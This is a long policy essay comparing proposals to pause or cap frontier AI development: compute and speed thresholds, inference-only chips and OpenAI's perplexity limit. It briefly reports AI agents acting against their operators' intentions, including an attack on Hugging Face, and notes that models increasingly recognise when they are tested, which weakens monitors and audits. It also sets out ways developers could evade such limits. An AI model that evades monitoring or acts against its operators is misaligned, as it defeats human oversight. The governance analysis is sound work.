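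An imperfectly enforced ban could still be useful. If it reduced the yearly gain in efficiency from a factor of 3 to a factor of 1.5, a 10^24 FLOP training run could match a current 10^26 FLOP run after 11.4 years instead of 4.2. No evidence shows that a ban would achieve a reduction of that size. The technical body would also find it harder to account for secret discoveries when setting the threshold, because it would see only the methods that developers declared.

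The treaty could also prevent useful safety research. The technical body could exempt safety evaluations, medical technology and self-driving vehicles, even from the 10^24 limit. But researchers could not build more capable models to study how they go wrong or to help with safety research. Some AI companies hope to automate work on *alignment*, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. Scher and colleagues reply that the first systems able to help might not solve the problem quickly and might not be trustworthy. More capable systems would have a better chance of solving it, but would be more dangerous to build.

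That is a reasonable argument against relying on automated alignment research, but it does not show that safety research would go well without stronger models. Whether a long halt helps depends on how much researchers can learn from the models they already have.

Safety research would also be difficult to separate from capability research. Developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, to make models follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Barnett counts the same technique as algorithmic progress because it also makes models more useful. The treaty's technical body would have to decide whether a new method of this kind was permitted, and either the United States or China could veto its decision.

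## A Narrow Path and Keep the Future Human: limits on total training and on computing speed

The MIRI treaty would cap the size of a training run but not the speed of a declared data centre. Two other plans would cap both size and speed. *A Narrow Path* (2024) is by Andrea Miotti and colleagues at the campaign group ControlAI. *Keep the Future Human* (2025) is an essay by Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, and its *Appendixes* give the technical details. Both plans aim to prevent superintelligence and would ban training runs above 10^27 FLOP. Their speed limits differ by a factor of ten and cover slightly different activities.

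### From one limit to two

Miotti had already helped draft a treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (2023). It set two compute thresholds but no limit on computing speed. Above 10^21 FLOP, developers would have to show regulators that they had safeguards such as information security, risk assessments and outside audits. Above 10^24 FLOP, states would ban the development, possession and use of AI systems, including by their own armed forces. The parties would review the upper threshold at least once a year, and the treaty would take effect after only two ratifications.

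A year later, *A Narrow Path* set the threshold for its ban a thousand times higher. The next table compares these proposals with the MIRI treaty and the plan in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025).

| Proposal | Training supervised above | Training banned above | Speed supervised above | Speed banned above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 draft treaty | 10^21 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | None | None |
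| *A Narrow Path* | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP | 10^17 FLOP/s | 10^19 FLOP/s |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP | 10^18 FLOP/s | 10^20 FLOP/s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | None | 10^25 FLOP | None | None |
| MIRI treaty | 10^22 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | 16 H100s | None |

The figures for the last four plans come from Koopmanschap and Barten. Aguirre's own text has the same four numbers, and ControlAI's *UK DIP Brief* also requires a licence above 10^17 FLOP/s. Koopmanschap and Barten describe the lower thresholds in both plans as licensing, which fits *A Narrow Path* better than Aguirre's plan. Above his lower thresholds, Aguirre mainly asks developers to report and register their training runs, and owners of fast clusters to get regular permission to keep computing. His plan bases licences on what a model can do.

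Aguirre noted in 2025 that nobody had yet trained a model with 10^27 FLOP. His ban and Miotti's would therefore have stopped only future models, whereas the 2023 draft would also have outlawed models that companies were already selling.

### Three phases and four steps

*A Narrow Path* has three phases. In Phase 0, "Safety", governments would immediately pass laws and create regulators to stop anyone from building AI that people cannot control. *A Narrow Path* expects these measures, if carried out properly, to prevent superintelligence for 20 years. Phase 1, "Stability", would add international institutions to keep secret projects or rivalry between states from undoing the first phase. In Phase 2, "Flourishing", researchers would work out how to build very powerful AI that stays under human control.

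*Local Detours on a Narrow Path* describes Phase 0 as a 20-year moratorium on the most powerful models. Phase 0 would still let licensed developers train models with up to 10^27 FLOP, so development could continue for some time after it began.

Phase 0 would introduce nearly all the limits together. Besides the training rules, ControlAI would make cloud companies and large data centres track their chips and check who their customers are. Anyone building on a licensed model would need a separate licence, which the regulator would grant automatically if the change did not make the model much more capable. The regulator could also ban particular dangerous abilities. ControlAI's *Country Agnostic DIP Brief* adds benchmarks of general intelligence to the compute thresholds. If crossing either kind of threshold were enough to trigger the rules, they would also cover models that met the benchmarks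 with unusually little computation.

Aguirre gives an example of how his plan might start in one country and spread:

| Step | Who acts | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Pause | US government | Companies are asked not to start training runs above 10^27 FLOP |
| 2. National oversight, within about a year | US regulator | Registration of runs above 10^25 FLOP; remote permission for clusters of 10^18 FLOP/s or more |
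| 3. International oversight | United States, China and other chip-making countries | A new agency, common rules for chips, and export controls against countries that stay out |
| 4. Enforcement | The new agency and its members | Chips report directly to the agency; limits on computation become law |

In this example the training limit comes first and by itself. The request in step 1 does not cover how fast companies run their models, and a binding limit on that speed comes only in step 4. For a year or more, developers could run existing models on chips they had meant to use for training. Elsewhere in the essay, Aguirre recommends that countries impose both caps, without putting either first, and he treats them as a pair in his risk tiers.

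A model's tier depends on how many of three properties it is strong in: autonomy, generality and intelligence. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is strong only in intelligence, so its developer could train it freely but might need approval for some uses. The developer of a model strong in two properties would have to register it before training and pass independent audits before release. For a model strong in all three, the government would have to approve a safety plan before training began. Any model that exceeded either computing limit would be banned until an international agreement raised that limit.

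Aguirre would also make companies liable for harm from the most dangerous systems, even without proof that they had been careless. Models at or below one-tenth of both caps would be exempt. He wants the liability law early because courts can apply it while regulators are still writing detailed standards. The EU AI Act took effect about three and a half years after it was proposed.

### How a speed limit delays a breach

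The shortest possible training time is the total computation divided by the hardware's speed. The following times assume that every chip runs at its full rated speed, which is 10^15 FLOP/s for an H100.

| Speed limit | Equivalent in H100s | Time for 10^25 FLOP | Time for 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^17 FLOP/s | 100 | 3.2 years | 317 years |
| 10^18 FLOP/s | 1,000 | 116 days | 32 years |
| 10^19 FLOP/s | 10,000 | 12 days | 3.2 years |
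| 10^20 FLOP/s | 100,000 | 28 hours | 116 days |

Real clusters are slower. If the chips averaged 40% of their rated speed, each run would take two and a half times as long.

A limit on total training alone does not guarantee enough time to respond to a violation, because a developer could legally own a cluster fast enough to break the limit within days. The 2023 draft required states to practise stopping a training run before, or immediately after, it crossed the 10^24 FLOP threshold, which a cluster working at 10^20 FLOP/s would cross in less than three hours. The same cluster would need 116 days to reach 10^27 FLOP, and one limited to 10^19 FLOP/s would need more than three years. These delays would give inspectors time to notice the run and governments time to respond.

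*AI Breakout Time* argues that governments should base limits on this kind of delay, so that a skilled, well-funded team would need some minimum time to get from a permitted model to a dangerous one. It also argues that caps on chips or training compute are a poor substitute. A speed limit is a rough way to create the delay, but how long the delay lasts depends on how much computation a dangerous model needs, which nobody knows.

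A speed limit of 10^19 FLOP/s would restrict a single site much more than the limit on total training does. Six months of training at full speed is about 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP, less than a sixth of the permitted total. Reaching the total would take more than three years, and few developers would want to spend that long on one run while methods improve. The biggest American training runs of 2025 used clusters of about 100,000 chips. If the speed limit applies to whole clusters, as the licensing rule for data centres suggests, the owners of these clusters would have to divide them or switch most of the chips off.

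Koopmanschap and Barten put the two speed limits in the same row of their table, but Aguirre's limit applies to running a model. Keep the Future Human defines it as the rate of computation that goes into a model's outputs. It would cover only part of training, such as reinforcement learning, so the 116 days would not follow from his speed limit alone.

Aguirre's main protection against a sudden breach during training is the remote permission for clusters of 10^18 FLOP/s or more. Each chip would be licensed for a small amount of computation and would then need a new signal to continue. If the regulator withheld the signal, the run would stop. This could stop a run much faster than an inspection could, provided nobody had found a way around the lock. Aguirre thinks updates to existing chips could provide a first version, but a robust one would need new hardware.

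### Limits on running models

A limit on the speed of inference also restricts internal use. A language model performs roughly two operations per active parameter for each token, or short piece of text, that it produces. A model with a trillion active parameters would need about 2 × 10^12 FLOP per token. At 10^20 FLOP/s, it could produce 50 million tokens a second, enough for a million copies writing 50 tokens a second each. At 10^19 FLOP/s, 100,000 copies could run at the same speed.

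Whether those copies count as one system depends on how their computation is counted. Aguirre would trace every computation that could have affected a given output. A million copies sharing their results on a research project would count together, but a million unrelated customer conversations would not. This distinction is useful, but his suggested shortcut of using the cluster's total speed would count the conversations together too. Tracing the connections exactly would require far more detailed records.

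Even with exact records, 10^20 FLOP/s is a loose limit on internal use. A company that could run a million capable AI researchers at once would have a much larger research staff than any AI company has today. The cap might stop the largest automated research projects, but it would still allow plenty of research that makes the training limit less effective.

### Better methods and scattered sites

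A discovery that makes training more efficient shortens the warning that a speed limit provides, and it can also weaken the limit on total training. Suppose a dangerous model needs 10^28 FLOP and the fastest cluster runs at 10^20 FLOP/s. A developer that broke the rules would need 3.2 years to train it. If methods became ten times as efficient, which takes a little over two years at a threefold yearly gain, the same model would need 10^27 FLOP and 116 days. It would also fall within the limit on total training, so a developer could build it without breaking the rules.

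Aguirre accepts that such gains could soon make a fixed limit useless, and the international agency he proposes could lower the cap to keep up. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that officials run a broad set of capability tests on each new model and lower the cap whenever a model reaches a given score with less computation than earlier ones needed. They don't say which tests to use, and they recommend a large safety margin because the tests are imprecise. A similar method could reset a speed limit, although lowering it would also slow services that people already use.

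A developer might also divide a run among many sites. Ten clusters, each running at 10^19 FLOP/s, would have a combined speed of 10^20 FLOP/s. They could reach 10^27 FLOP in 116 days, instead of the 3.2 years one cluster would need, if they lost no time exchanging data. In practice they would lose some, but methods for training over slow connections are improving. The limit on total training would still apply to the combined run, which is one reason to keep both limits even where the speed limit looks stricter.

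Aguirre's rules for counting computation are designed for such cases. The total for a model includes data preparation, fine-tuning and, for a distilled model, the training of the larger model that supplied the examples. A developer could not train a teacher with 8 × 10^26 FLOP and a student with 3 × 10^26 and claim that both were under the limit, because the student's total would be 1.1 × 10^27. The rules leave a gap, however, because if a developer trains several models and keeps only the best, the others do not count. A company could use many times the permitted total on trial runs, provided that no computation from a failed trial went into the final model.

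Hardware could enforce some of these rules. Chips could be built to connect only to others on an approved list. They could also show roughly where they are by answering a signed message. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within a millisecond is at most 150 kilometres away. But the remote-permission rule applies only to chips joined by fast connections into a cluster of at least 10^18 FLOP/s. A hundred sites just below that speed could avoid the rule, and together they would be almost as fast as one cluster at Aguirre's upper limit. The rules would still require their owners to register a large training run.

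Neither plan fully addresses undeclared data centres. Aguirre expects his plan to need little surveillance because only a handful of companies make the relevant chips, and Koopmanschap and Barten find that it includes none of their methods for detecting hidden data centres. *A Narrow Path* includes satellites, aircraft and power monitoring, which could often detect a data centre at the plan's upper speed limit, but probably not one at its licensing threshold. The plan also lacks the whistleblower protections that were in the 2023 draft.

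### Conditions that governments would have to judge

According to *A Narrow Path*, Phase 2 can begin once the development of rogue superintelligence has been prevented and a stable international system is in place. The plan sets no numerical threshold for either condition, so governments that wanted to resume development could declare the system stable after a few quiet years, while others could cite any dispute as evidence that it was not. The plan also relies on national regulators being independent of politicians, which is hard to imagine in China, where the Communist Party supervises state agencies.

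Some of Aguirre's conditions are clearer. Step 2 has a rough deadline, and his agency could raise the cap if developers could offer safety guarantees about as strong as a mathematical proof. That test would be demanding, but people could examine the proof. His first step is much less certain. The United States could lift its pause if other countries refused to take similar measures, but he does not specify how many must cooperate or by when. His risk tiers, by contrast, keep the ban in force until an international agreement lifts it. A government that adopted both rules would have to decide which applied if negotiations with China failed.

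The first step may have to depend on a political condition, because no measurement can make two governments want an agreement. Later steps could depend on something inspectors can count. For example, Phase 2 could begin only after inspectors had located 95% of the world's frontier AI chips and monitored them for two years. Epoch AI's public count had matched only 15% of those chips to particular buildings, so the condition would be far from met today. Meeting it would not show that the agreement was politically stable, but the requirement would make it harder for governments to declare success early.

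## The hardwired pause: stopping training chips while inference continues

Miotti's and Aguirre's plans would regulate how people use chips that can train a model. In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers proposed changing the chips themselves. Their working paper describes a "hardwired pause", which would stop the training of new frontier models for about ten years but let people keep using existing ones. Two of the researchers, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday of the University of California, Berkeley, explained the proposal in a Nautilus interview, *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. They also wrote an op-ed in Mint with the economist Barry Eichengreen, *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*.

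Factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and make *inference-only chips* instead. Once enough of these were available, owners would retire their older chips. The plan assumes that the United States and China both want a pause, provided each can verify the other's compliance.

The technology largely determines this order. If owners retired their old chips first, people would lose the AI services they already use. New chips usually take years to design and manufacture, and longer to replace older ones, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). So for the first few years, the pause would depend on inspectors watching chips that can still train models.

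### How a chip could run a model but not train one

During training, a chip runs the model forwards to get an output, works backwards to find how each weight contributed to the error, and then changes the weights. Inference needs only the forward step. Holliday told Nautilus that an inference-only chip would restrict certain operations needed for training, but he did not name them. The backward calculation and the changes to the weights are the obvious candidates. The backward calculation would be hard to block on a general-purpose chip, because it mostly uses the same matrix multiplications as inference.

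Fixing the weights looks more promising. The op-ed's example is a model-specific integrated circuit, a chip with the design and weights of one approved model built into it. Taalas already makes such chips, and *AI baked into silicon*, a blog post, describes how it can adapt its chip to a different model in roughly two months by altering two of about 100 metal layers. Few customers want a chip that runs only one model when a better model appears every few months, but a pause would remove that drawback.

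However, if an approved model turned out to have a dangerous flaw, its owner might have to replace the chips to correct it, because the weights are built in. A factory that can switch models in two months could also switch to an unapproved one, so inspectors would have to check the designs as well as count the chips. A programmable chip that accepted only approved models would be easier to update, but someone might bypass that restriction.

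### New chips and old ones

The plan depends on how few companies can make advanced chips. Only the Dutch company ASML supplies extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the smallest circuits. Their mirrors come only from the German firm Zeiss, and shipping one machine takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes. Koopmanschap and Barten note that only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips use, and that TSMC dominates the advanced packaging that joins memory to processor. They think governments could halt production altogether and that nobody can currently build a secret factory for frontier chips. Fithian says China has come closest to making everything itself but still needs foreign components.

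The factories that make AI chips also make phone chips. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that monitors could tell the two apart. Under the hardwired plan, monitors would also have to tell training chips from inference chips, which could be harder.

Existing chips are considerably harder to track than new production, according to *The Closing Window*. Fithian expects the paper trail to help, because a company that buys $10 million of computers will report the purchase to claim it against tax. This is a good argument for private companies, but armies and intelligence services don't have that tax incentive.

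He also argues that cheating would have to happen on an enormous scale to matter. He estimates that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading model, took four to six months to train on more than 100,000 chips. An evader would have to pretend that a similar number of chips were being used for something other than training.

A fleet of 100,000 chips is about 0.5% of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that Epoch AI counted. If a census missed 1% of the world's chips, and those were as fast as the ones that trained Astra, they could be enough for two training runs of that size at once. An evader would still have to gather, power and conceal the chips, or train across scattered sites.

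Better training methods would reduce the number of chips needed to train a given model. At the middle of Fithian's range, Astra needed about 500,000 chip-months (100,000 chips for five months). A model that needed ten times as much compute would take 5 million chip-months with today's methods. If training efficiency tripled every year, the same model would take about 20,600 chip-months after five years and only 85 after ten, or 17 chips for five months. If efficiency grew by a factor of 1.5 a year, the model would take about 87,000 chip-months after ten years, or about 17,000 chips for five months.

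The threefold rate might not last for a decade, particularly once researchers had fewer chips for experiments. But the calculation shows how much the proposed duration depends on research slowing down. The op-ed says a pause could last "a decade or more", depending partly on gains in training efficiency, but it does not propose limiting research into training methods.

### The overhang argument

A government could ban large training runs instead of requiring redesigned chips. The main objection is that factories would keep making chips, and the chips' owners could use the whole stock for training on the day the ban ended.

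People began pressing this objection in 2023, after an open letter signed by more than 1,000 researchers and technology experts asked AI companies to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. *Pause For Thought* summarises a debate about pausing AI that Ben West, of the Center for Effective Altruism, hosted later that year. Many of the participants had signed the letter, but none argued for its six-month pause. Most people thought the companies needed longer than that to prepare their next big models anyway.

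According to the overhang argument, AI progress comes from better methods and better hardware. A pause might slow research into methods slightly, because researchers would have fewer large models to test them on, but it would not slow hardware progress at all. When a six-month pause ended, companies would make six months' worth of progress in one jump, and they would miss the chance to find and correct problems in the intermediate models.

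*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of a pause agreed by two rival countries, assumes that the compute a developer owns doubles every six months. This rate is not measured, but it shows how an overhang could grow. The next table combines it with a threefold yearly gain in the efficiency of training methods.

| Length of training ban | Growth in compute | Gain from better methods | Growth in effective compute |
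|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2 times | 1.7 times | 3.5 times |
| 1 year | 4 times | 3 times | 12 times |
| 2 years | 16 times | 9 times | 144 times |
| 3 years | 64 times | 27 times | 1,728 times |

After two years, a developer could start a run with sixteen times as much computation as before the ban and finish it in the same number of months. If methods had also improved, that run would be equivalent to 144 runs from before the ban.

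Without the ban, the developer would have owned the same chips after two years, but would already have trained several models of intermediate size. The strength of the argument therefore depends on how much developers and the public would have learned from each of those models. The table may also overstate the growth, since companies that could not train would probably buy fewer chips unless demand for inference rose quickly enough to make up the difference.

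Growing stockpiles of chips can also undermine a pause before it ends. In Gan's example, the lagging country would need 12 months to catch up with the frozen frontier if it broke the agreement at the start, but only 5.74 months if it did so at month 24, because it would have more chips. Its rival would then have less time to detect the breach and respond.

Gan calculates that when this catch-up time falls below 6.89 months, the monitoring needed to prevent a breach costs more than cooperation is worth. In the example, this happens after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring delays it to month 31.8, and doubling the cost makes the agreement unworkable from the start. These dates are illustrative because they depend on assumed national payoffs, but the mechanism would affect any long pause during which chips accumulate.

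### Answers to the overhang

Governments could lift a ban in stages. Suppose that after a two-year ban they allowed training runs as large as those before the ban, then doubled the permitted size every three months. If compute kept doubling every six months, the limit would take another two years to catch up with what developers could otherwise train. Developers would still build the intermediate models, but at twice the normal pace. Inspectors would have to keep working throughout, while companies with idle chips pressed for a faster schedule. A government that foresaw a large jump might also keep a temporary ban in place indefinitely.

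Supporters of a stronger pause replied that it should stop chips from accumulating. *We need a hardware moratorium now*, a forum post, argues that governments should limit chip production instead of use, because data centres are easy to hide and chip factories are not. The American politicians Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed a related bill. According to Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI*, which opposes the bill, it would outlaw building additional AI computing power in the United States, along with related exports. The bill would limit new capacity for inference as well as training, but only in one country, so it faces another objection from 2023, that China will catch up if America pauses alone.

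The hardwired plan would prevent most of the hardware overhang while letting inference grow. The stock of training-capable chips would shrink instead of doubling, and in Gan's model, extra chips would no longer help a country that broke the agreement catch up faster with each passing month. But chip factories would stay open, so when the pause ended they could go back to making training chips much sooner than if governments had closed them. Training methods would also keep improving unless a separate rule restricted that research.

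The remaining reply is that a jump would be less dangerous if safety research advanced in the meantime. In Gan's model, a year of safety research at the normal rate cuts the danger at every later level of capability to about 36% of what it would have been. Gan chose that reduction to match a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the figure is not evidence that research would go that well. The model also counts danger per unit of capability gained, regardless of speed, so a sudden jump is worse only because it leaves less time for safety research. It therefore does not test whether sudden progress is dangerous in itself.

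*AI pause will likely backfire*, also from the 2023 debate, argues that safety research is unlikely to flourish while capability research is on hold, because the two are almost inseparable. The objection is weaker against a pause that begins now, since researchers could study much stronger models than they had in 2023. The op-ed also suggests internationally governed "scientific preserves", where researchers could use training-capable chips for declared and transparent work. These would allow some experiments that the rest of the plan rules out, but they would also concentrate the best remaining hardware in a few places. An agreement would have to specify who controlled that hardware if a government withdrew.

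### Reinforcement learning and the line between training and inference

Reinforcement learning makes training and inference difficult to separate, because the model uses inference to produce many attempts at a problem as part of its training. Producing a token takes about two operations per active parameter, and by a common rule of thumb learning from one takes about six. Suppose a developer generates eight attempts of equal length and trains the model only on the best. Generating them takes 16 units of arithmetic and learning takes six, so inference accounts for 73% of the total. If the model learned from all eight, inference would account for 25%. An inspector who found a data centre running only inference therefore could not be sure that it wasn't helping to train a model elsewhere.

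*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes an agreement under which monitors would check that chips did only permitted work, such as inference on existing models. The restriction to existing models matters most for reinforcement learning, in which the weights change after each round and the chips that generate the attempts need the new weights. Monitors could rule out the usual form of reinforcement learning by confirming that the weights on those chips stayed the same for months. It would not be enough to confirm that the chips were doing inference, because generating attempts is itself inference.

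Slowing the connections between chips would not help much. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* discusses a proposal to prevent owners from building a cluster large enough for frontier training by holding communication outside an authorised group of chips below 1 gigabyte a second. But a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes. At just under the limit, a group of chips could receive a complete new set of weights in about 17 minutes. It could then generate attempts for hours and send back only text, which takes up very little space.

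Slow connections hinder pretraining less than they used to. Start-ups have pretrained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds. These models are far smaller than frontier models, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a warning that bandwidth limits are becoming less useful as low-bandwidth training methods improve.

Neither the Nautilus interview nor the op-ed discusses reinforcement learning, but chips with built-in weights would solve much of the problem because they could generate attempts only from the original model. A developer could train on those attempts once using other hardware, but could not run the improved model on the chips to produce the next round. The chips would offer less protection if some of their weights were adjustable. On programmable chips that accept only approved models, each updated version would need approval,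 so the approving body would have to notice that it was authorising training one step at a time.

During the transition, however, most inference would still run on ordinary chips that can also be used for training. Fithian says inspectors can check that owners have set up these chips to make training difficult, but that the verification tools are still in development and will probably take some time to become reliable. Monitoring would therefore be hardest in the plan's first years, before the new chips could make it easier.

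### What unlimited inference leaves open

The pause would do nothing about dangers from existing models. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) notes that those dangers call for controls on inference. Nautilus introduces the hardwired plan with recent incidents in which AI agents acted in ways their operators had not intended, including an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. Pausing training would not prevent such attacks, but approval tests might if they kept the most dangerous models off the new chips.

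Developers could also put the money saved on training into more inference. Existing models can do better when they have longer to work on a question, and owners can run more copies of them. *The Closing Window* lists ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. It rates "new paradigms and inference scaling" as almost impossible to reverse, whereas it rates training spread across many sites as only difficult to reverse.

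Holliday argues that inference-only chips would prevent AI systems from improving themselves by training their successors. A model running on these chips could still propose better training methods or design experiments, which people could try on hidden chips or save for the end of the pause. Models could also spend ten years writing training data for later models. Anyone with a few unregistered training chips could use that data for distillation, although this would mostly help them match the approved models, not surpass them.

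*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests that software could screen all prompts, tool use and outputs for forbidden research. But inference needs relatively few chips, so this method would give high confidence only if it covered nearly every relevant cluster. It would also involve reading an enormous number of private conversations, whereas inspectors can count chips without reading any.

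The list of approved models would also protect companies that already had a frontier model from new competitors, since nobody could train a new one. The op-ed concedes that these companies could become privileged monopolists unless governments regulated them. These companies would also have a strong reason to finish one more model before the list closed, so announcing the pause long in advance could speed up training in the meantime.

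*How to pace the US frontier*, from the AI Futures Project, describes a stricter rule on inference. Its simplest option is a temporary pause in which American companies might have to use all their compute on inference for outside customers. The pause would need no new chips. It would stop training runs and also leave the companies' own researchers, including those working on safety, without compute. The AI Futures Project regards it as a stopgap until rules that allow training to resume are ready.

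## OpenAI's perplexity proposal: a limit on pretraining progress

A limit can also apply to the result of pretraining instead of the chips or computation that go into it. On 22 November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed such a limit in the company's essay *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). It would be based partly on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and would hold until researchers could better understand and monitor AI. The essay also includes scores for OpenAI's models, though AI companies normally keep such scores secret. Readers can use them to estimate what a similar limit would have prevented if developers had adopted it in 2023.

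### How perplexity works

At each step in a text, a language model gives a probability to every token that might come next. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) describes how to turn these probabilities into a score. The score is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually appeared, averaged over the whole text. Researchers call this average the log-perplexity or the loss.

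Suppose a line of code has four tokens, and a model gave the correct ones these probabilities:

| Token | Probability | Negative logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Second | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| Third | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| Fourth | 0.10 | 2.30 |

The logarithms add up to about 4.61, so the log-perplexity is 1.15. The perplexity is e^1.15, or about 3.2, so the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 3.2 equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a log-perplexity of zero. Since lower scores are better, a limit would be a value that developers agree not to go below.

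OpenAI scores its models between pretraining and post-training. The test is a fixed snapshot of company code that OpenAI keeps out of the training data, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Microsoft has since published a score on the same test for its model MAI-Base-2, in a statement reproduced by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026). The last column of the table converts each score into the typical (geometric mean) probability that the model assigned to the correct token.

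| Model or level | Log-perplexity | Probability of correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| Microsoft's MAI-Base-2 | 0.819 | 44% |
| OpenAI model that began solving open mathematics problems | about 0.76 | 47% |
| Level at which Pachocki expects further new capabilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% |

These small differences add up over a long text. The gap between GPT-4 and the mathematics model is 0.15 per token, or 15 over a passage of 100 tokens. The newer model would therefore give the correct passage a probability e^15 (more than three million) times as high.

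### The proposal and its missing numbers

Pachocki thinks pretraining creates a model's abilities and later work mostly draws them out. With a score of 0.91, GPT-4 could make good use of *chain-of-thought reasoning*, which means writing out intermediate steps before answering. OpenAI's models became much better at mathematics and at breaking into computer systems once their scores fell below 0.8. Nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score, and Pachocki does not claim to know what will appear at 0.70.

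He also expects AI, perhaps as soon as 2027, to speed up research into pretraining more than research into monitoring. Log-perplexity is already falling faster. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the AI testing organisation METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted a trend to OpenAI's figures in which log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Getting from 0.76 to 0.70 would take a developer 2.7 years at the slower rate and less than five months at the faster one. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investment in research and computation, and to a lesser extent to automation.

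Under the proposal, developers would agree on a first limit, based on perplexity "and other measurements", and on a milestone they must reach before passing that limit. Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Reaching the milestone would trigger the move to the next limit, which developers would set in the same way, producing a sequence of limits.

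Pachocki did not give a value for the first limit or a starting date, Business Standard noted. He also did not settle on a milestone or say who would decide whether developers had reached it, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). David Manheim's *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* (2026) reports that several OpenAI employees soon replied to critics that this was not yet a specific proposal.

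The milestone may be the harder of the two to choose. Pachocki expects current auditing methods to get worse as perplexity falls, and models to get better at recognising when someone is testing them. A new monitor that works on a model at 0.76 might therefore fail on one at 0.70. Developers could not check this beforehand, because they would have to rely on the monitor to lift the limit before they could build the second model. Zach Stein-Perlman, replying to Manheim, argues that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume, or is likely to find out soon.

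Spacing the later limits would also be difficult. Some of any text is unpredictable, so log-perplexity has a floor above zero, and nobody knows where it is. Moving from 0.76 to 0.70 would remove 13% of the avoidable error if the floor for OpenAI's code were 0.30, but 38% if it were 0.60. Pachocki warns that near the floor, small improvements in the score would correspond to larger gains in ability, so equal steps between limits would allow increasingly large gains.

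### What a limit in 2023 would have prevented

Suppose that after GPT-4's release in March 2023, developers had agreed not to train any model with a log-perplexity below 0.90 on OpenAI's test. GPT-4, at 0.91, would have been just within the limit.

Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's plot as showing that pretraining scores changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. He concludes that OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models. The main exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model with a better score. So the limit would probably have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed most of OpenAI's other models until the end of 2025.

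Those models improved enormously at software tasks. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes about half the time. The figures below come from Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. He gives no number for GPT-5.2, but writes that the 12-hour estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was twice GPT-5.2's.

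| Model | Release | Time horizon | Compared with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds | One-eighth |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | 1 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | 10 times |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | 45 times |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | About 6 hours | 90 times |

From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, log-perplexity fell by 0.08 and the time horizon grew eightfold, but from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, log-perplexity hardly changed and the time horizon grew about ninetyfold. Progress also sped up during this period. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on METR's updated estimates, reports that horizons doubled about every three and a half months among models released in 2024 and 2025, compared with METR's earlier estimate of seven months. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* links a similar acceleration on other measures to three changes that arrived at about the same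 time: more computation for inference, heavier use of reinforcement learning, and models that write out their reasoning.

The ninetyfold figure is rough. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, and its staff called the measurement extremely noisy. But if GPT-5.2's true horizon were only two hours, the growth would still be thirtyfold. More seriously, METR's tasks are well defined and easy to check, which suits reinforcement learning. Epoch AI found no acceleration on another test, which gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Post-training may have made up for the lack of pretraining progress much better on some kinds of work than on others.

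Developers turned to post-training without any rule limiting pretraining. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* recounts late-2024 reports by Bloomberg and The Information that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI were all disappointed by recent large training runs. The period shows that other methods could raise capability while pretraining scores stood still, but not how much money a binding limit would have shifted to those methods. A limit might have shifted more, because developers would have had no reason to keep paying for larger runs.

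However, a limit would have ruled out some of the large models that helped to improve small ones. The research firm SemiAnalysis claimed that Anthropic finished Claude 3.5 Opus but, instead of releasing it, used it to produce training data for the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet and to judge that model's answers. It hinted that OpenAI was doing the same with the model that became GPT-4.5. If GPT-4.5 contributed much to GPT-5 and its successors, the limit would have prevented part of the ninetyfold growth.

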